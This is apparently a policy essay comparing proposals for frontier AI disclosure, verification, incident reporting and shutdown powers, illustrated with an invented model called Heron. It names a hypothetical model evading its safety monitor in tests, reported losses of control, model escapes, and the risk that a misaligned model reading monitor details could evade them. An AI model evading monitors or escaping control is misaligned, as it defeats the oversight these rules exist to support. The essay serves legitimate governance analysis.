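In September 2026, Newsom asked for a wider definition of a reportable incident. The California Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and it proposed many more changes than he had requested. Academics, Anthropic and a former Trump administration official had already made their own proposals. Together, these plans would have developers report something at every stage, from planning a training run to the months after release. California's plan also includes powers that go well beyond disclosure.

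### Before a large training run

SB 53 doesn't require developers to tell anyone before training a frontier model. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of large AI models. New York's new register will list companies rather than models.

Suppose a registry had required Heron's developer to enter the planned compute and start date before training began. If the company registered a run of 3 × 10^26 operations and a year later had released no model trained with that much compute, an official could ask what happened to the model. Officials would learn little about the model's danger from the entry, but it would help them decide whom to question and when.

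Two of the three proposers are still involved in the debate. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on the November report, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Cuéllar is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

Dean Ball, a former Trump official, drafted a federal law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), that would cover developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the preceding 36 months. A start-up that spent $400 million a year would cross that line in its third year, even if it had no customers and so never came near California's revenue threshold. In *Be It Enacted*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily on research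 and plans to release nothing until it reaches "superintelligence". A rule that applied only at release would miss everything the company did before then.

These companies would have to publish a safety framework that explains who authorises a training run and what would make the company stop one. The public would learn the procedure but would not be notified of particular runs. A newcomer would have 120 days to publish its framework after the spending first appeared in its audited accounts, so it could finish training its first frontier model before the deadline.

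Ball's draft would also bar states for three years from adopting or enforcing their own disclosure mandates on how developers train, evaluate and release models. This would suspend much of SB 53. Ball considers the federal disclosures a modest burden on companies in exchange for that relief.

### During training and internal use

According to Inc. Russia, the UK's AI Security Institute warned the prime minister in a letter of 30 November 2026 that companies increasingly use their strongest models in-house for months before release, and may never release some of them. SB 53's confidential quarterly summaries cover this period, but the law doesn't specify what they must contain.

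Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose 15 questions that could fill the gap. They apply to any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining computing systems. They still apply if customers can use the model too, so Heron's developer would have to keep answering them after the October release.

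The questions fall into four categories. The entries for Heron in this table are invented.

| Category | What the developer would report | Example entry for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, their scores on tests of AI research, and their share of the company's internal computing | "Heron solves 60% of our hacking problems. Our best public model solves 35%." |
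| Usage | The tasks, how long models work without human direction, and how much of their work on training systems an expert reviews | "Heron writes training code for up to six hours at a time. Engineers review 70% of the changes to our training systems." |
| Safety mitigations | The safeguards, how the company has tried to defeat them, and the results of tests for misalignment | "A second model monitors Heron. In deliberate tests, Heron evaded it in 4 of 200 attempts." |
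| Governance | Who has access, which uses the company forbids, which behaviours it watches for and how it would respond | "About 300 staff have access. Heron may not alter its own weights." |

These entries show that nobody checks 30% of the changes to the systems that will train Heron's successor, and that the monitor sometimes misses what Heron does. An official who read them could ask about both problems. A summary that said only that the company had assessed internal risk and found it acceptable would omit them.

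Charnock and colleagues would start with four answers if 15 are too many. The company would describe which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it plans to respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards it uses, and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. It would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly.

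The company would have to judge which changes are significant, much as SB 53 lets it decide when a modification is substantial. Charnock and colleagues discuss a stricter trigger, under which the company would file again whenever a change undermined its previous argument that the model was safe to use. They would also have the company report new kinds of sensitive work, even if it thought the old argument still held. This seems sensible, because a company that has just given Heron a new job would find it hard to be sure that the job is harmless.

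California's advisers also want developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters. Current figures on this automation come from companies that choose to share them. For example, OpenAI's researchers each direct AI agents that do almost six working days' worth of work per day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's letter. A compute figure would be easier for officials to check than an estimate like this, because they could compare it with data centre logs. They would need a clear rule on what to count, because even an engineer who asks an AI agent to fix one bug in the training code is automating a small part of AI development.

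*AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a different way to follow progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. A base model has been through only the first and largest phase of training. Regulators could use the measure to assess a base model before anyone has turned it into a product, but companies would have to use the same text for their figures to be comparable.

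The AI Security Institute plans to publish draft standards on the transparency of automated research, but they will be voluntary.

### Before release

Anthropic's July 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* concentrates on the period just before release. A company would write a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, name a corporate officer responsible for it and, before deploying a model, confirm that it had carried out the plan. It would publish the plan, a certificate of compliance and a system card with test results.

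SB 53 became law two months later with much the same core, but without the officer or the certificate. Both could be useful. If Heron's biology filter is running late, an officer who has to sign the plan will probably want to see the filter working before October. But Anthropic's proposal does not require companies to report incidents or internal use, and it gives them a 30-day "right to cure", which would presumably let them avoid a penalty by fixing a violation quickly.

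Anthropic would identify frontier models partly by their performance in evaluations. This could cover a small but capable model like o1-mini, which a compute threshold misses. But a developer that hadn't run the evaluations could say it didn't know whether the law applied, so the law would also have to require testing.

Outsiders can't easily check any of these reports. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record can later be used against them. That seems optimistic, given how many losses of control OpenAI left unpublished, according to California's lawsuit.

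California's advisers propose that licensed independent verification organisations turn state standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously, and give regulators their unredacted findings. This would be a considerable change, because Cal OES now gets a summary that the company writes about itself. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let the attorney general read an unredacted audit report on request, according to the California Legislature.

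The plan builds on SB 813 and AB 1405, the laws on verification organisations and AI auditors that Newsom signed in September. AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence and integrity. Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up work on both laws.

According to the California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version of SB 813, an ordinary auditor would have checked whether a system met California's legal requirements, while a verification organisation could also have judged whether it went substantially beyond them. The November report proposes making verification compulsory instead of voluntary, and letting the state revoke the licence of a verifier that loses its independence or lacks technical expertise.

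Outside testers can find problems that a developer has missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR has also assessed the risks of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave it access to their most capable models. But the companies had to agree to this testing. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the work continues.

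The November report suggests that the state consider assigning verifiers itself. If officials chose who tested Heron, the verifier wouldn't lose its next contract for writing a harsh report, as it could under Illinois' audits. The state would need enough competent verifiers to choose from, and it may have to compete with the developers to hire people who understand these models.

### After release

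The November report would shorten California's deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and cover more kinds of incident. The wider coverage matters more than the shorter deadline. Under California's SB 53, OpenAI probably didn't have to report its alert of 27 June at all, and a 48-hour deadline would have fallen only a day before New York's.

Legislators could borrow the definition of a critical safety incident in Ball's draft. It would cover theft of an unreleased model's weights even if nobody got hurt, loss of control that caused property loss, and the first time a model reached a danger threshold in the developer's own framework. If Heron gave expert-level help with a pathogen in a test in July, that result alone would be an incident, much like an alarming rat study under TSCA.

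However, Ball lets each developer decide in its framework whom to notify and how soon. His definition would work better with a fixed deadline and a named recipient, as in California's plan.

The November report also proposes extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Legislators had removed contractors from SB 53's protections, although a contractor who tests models for several developers may be unusually good at spotting a careless developer.

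Ball would also require any developer that has at least 25 million monthly users, and whose product children might foreseeably use, to publish a specification of how its model should behave. The specification would state the rules the model must never break and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. An annex would describe the protections for children and the evidence from testing those protections. Parents would have a reason to read it, as with the child protection plans in Utah's failed bill.

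### Where California's plan becomes restriction

The proposals on shutting down models differ in whether they require more than disclosure. Ball's draft would require a developer to say whether and how it can promptly shut down the copies it runs, so a developer that truthfully said it couldn't would still comply. The November report would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can, and those that couldn't would be breaking the law. It would also let the state order a shutdown.

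Officials could issue that order if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. Cal OES would then investigate and update its safety guidance. CalMatters describes the power as meant for cases where the company refuses to act.

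Baseline standards would also restrict developers. SB 53 lets Heron's developer decide what to promise in its framework. The November plan would have the state set minimum standards, and the company would not comply merely by disclosing that it had ignored them.

The last restriction is a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Wiblin, who supports the plan, explains that the state could cap the share of computing power a company devotes to having AI do AI research. The cap would restrict use rather than require disclosure, but officials couldn't enforce a cap of, say, 20% unless companies reported the figure. A company that expects a cap has a reason to avoid classifying its computing as automated research wherever it can.

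None of these recommendations was law in early December 2026. They aren't binding, and legislators could not introduce bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In a statement quoted by CalMatters, he singled out "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". He may also support the cap on AI research, but that looks like the hardest recommendation to pass because it would slow work that the companies consider essential.

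Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, and the Assembly's speaker has called AI safety a top priority, according to Wiblin. He thinks a court challenge is a bigger danger to the plan than Congress. Legislators could limit the damage from such a challenge by drafting the reporting duties to remain in force even if courts block the restrictions.

### What fuller disclosure would cost

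Detailed disclosure can weaken safeguards. If Heron's developer described how its monitor works, a hacker or a misaligned model that read the description could use it to evade the monitor. Charnock and colleagues reply that the risk depends on what is disclosed. A company can safely publish how it trains a model to behave well and send the details of particular safeguards to regulators through secure channels. SB 53 already exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests.

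That reply addresses the risk of publication but not the risk of theft. Every unredacted copy is another file to steal, and Cal OES would hold the secrets of several developers at once. For the most sensitive findings, officials could read the document at the company's office, as Massachusetts inspectors can with a factory's toxics plan. This would be slower but leave fewer copies.

Trade secrets raise a similar difficulty, because a sudden change in how a company uses its computing power might reveal a big training run months before release. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving percentages or broad summaries instead of exact quantities, and telling regulators first and the public after a short delay. These are good solutions, since an official can judge the trend without knowing how many chips the company owns. Some of the secrecy is also less valuable than it sounds, as Anthropic voluntarily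 disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from its Mythos Preview model.

Small developers have fewer people to spare for writing reports. Anthropic would exempt start-ups based on their revenue or research spending, and Ball's $1 billion threshold would have much the same effect. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of internal-use reports to come when a company first lists its models and sets up a reporting process, but they didn't estimate it.

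It is less clear who would have to comply with California's new standards. The Governor of California refers to standards for "all AI companies", while UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models. A ten-person firm that adapts someone else's model to answer plumbing questions shouldn't have to hire a licensed verifier. But exempting all small companies would also exempt a start-up that had trained a model as capable as Heron. Legislators could avoid both mistakes by exempting companies whose models score low on a short, cheap test of dangerous abilities.

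News of progress might also spur rivals on. If a competitor learned that Heron's developer had moved half its computing power to automated research, it might do the same. Charnock and colleagues would send such figures to regulators, or to third parties under confidentiality agreements. This protects against a race but gives up the public scrutiny that made some chemical companies cut their releases. Whether confidentiality is justified probably depends on the item. The case is good for the share of computing power used for automated research, but much weaker for the amount of a model's work that nobody reviews, since a rival gains little from knowing that.

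If six developers answered 15 questions every quarter, Cal OES would receive 360 answers a year, or 96 if it asked only the four priority questions. A few specialists could handle either number. The volume of incident reports is harder to predict and may exceed what staff can review, as happened at the EPA, which has a backlog of chemical reports. Under a broad enough definition of an incident, OpenAI alone might have filed more than 80 reports.

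Charnock and colleagues discuss letting a report's length depend on how much has changed, so that a company whose models and uses are the same as last quarter can mostly confirm its previous report. Licensed verifiers could also explain technical findings to officials. Even with both measures, Cal OES would need staff who can tell when a verifier is wrong. The November report proposes a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, with the proceeds going to CalCompute, a public computing service. Spending some of that money on analysts would do more for disclosure.

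### A sample schedule for one model

The schedule below combines the proposals and applies them to Heron, which finished training in June and went on sale in October. Like REACH, it would require more information as the product reaches more people. The last column marks the items that would mean little unless the law also required the developer to run specified tests.

| When | What the developer reports | Who sees it | Needs a duty to test? |
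|---|---|---|---|
| January, before training | Planned compute, start date and responsible officer | The state | No |
| June, before staff use Heron | Whether Heron can evade its monitor or sabotage code | The state | Yes |
| Every 90 days from June, or sooner after a significant change | Tasks, time without human direction, share of work reviewed and compute used for AI research | The state, with a public summary | No, but the company must keep records |
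| Every 90 days from June | How Heron's dangerous abilities differ from those of public models | The state, with a public summary | Yes |
| Within 48 hours | The first time Heron reaches a danger threshold | The state | Yes |
| September, before release | A licensed verifier's unredacted findings | The state, with a public summary | Yes |
| October, at release | Intended uses, safeguards and a certificate that the company followed its framework | The public | No |
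| October, at release | Results of tests for catastrophic risk, with safeguards on and off | The public, with redactions | Yes |
| Within 48 hours | Escapes and thefts of weights, even if nobody is hurt | The state | No, but the company must monitor Heron |
| March, after retraining in chemistry | New results for chemical and biological weapons | The state and the public | Yes |

The company could fill in the unmarked rows from invoices, logs and staff records, and an inspector could check most of them against the same records. For the marked rows, especially the 48-hour rule for danger thresholds, a developer that had not looked for anything could comply by reporting that it had found nothing.

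A duty to test would have to cover the quality of the tests. Otherwise, a week of easy questions would fill the September row as well as two months of serious work. The verifier would also need to report how long it spent testing and which tests it couldn't run.
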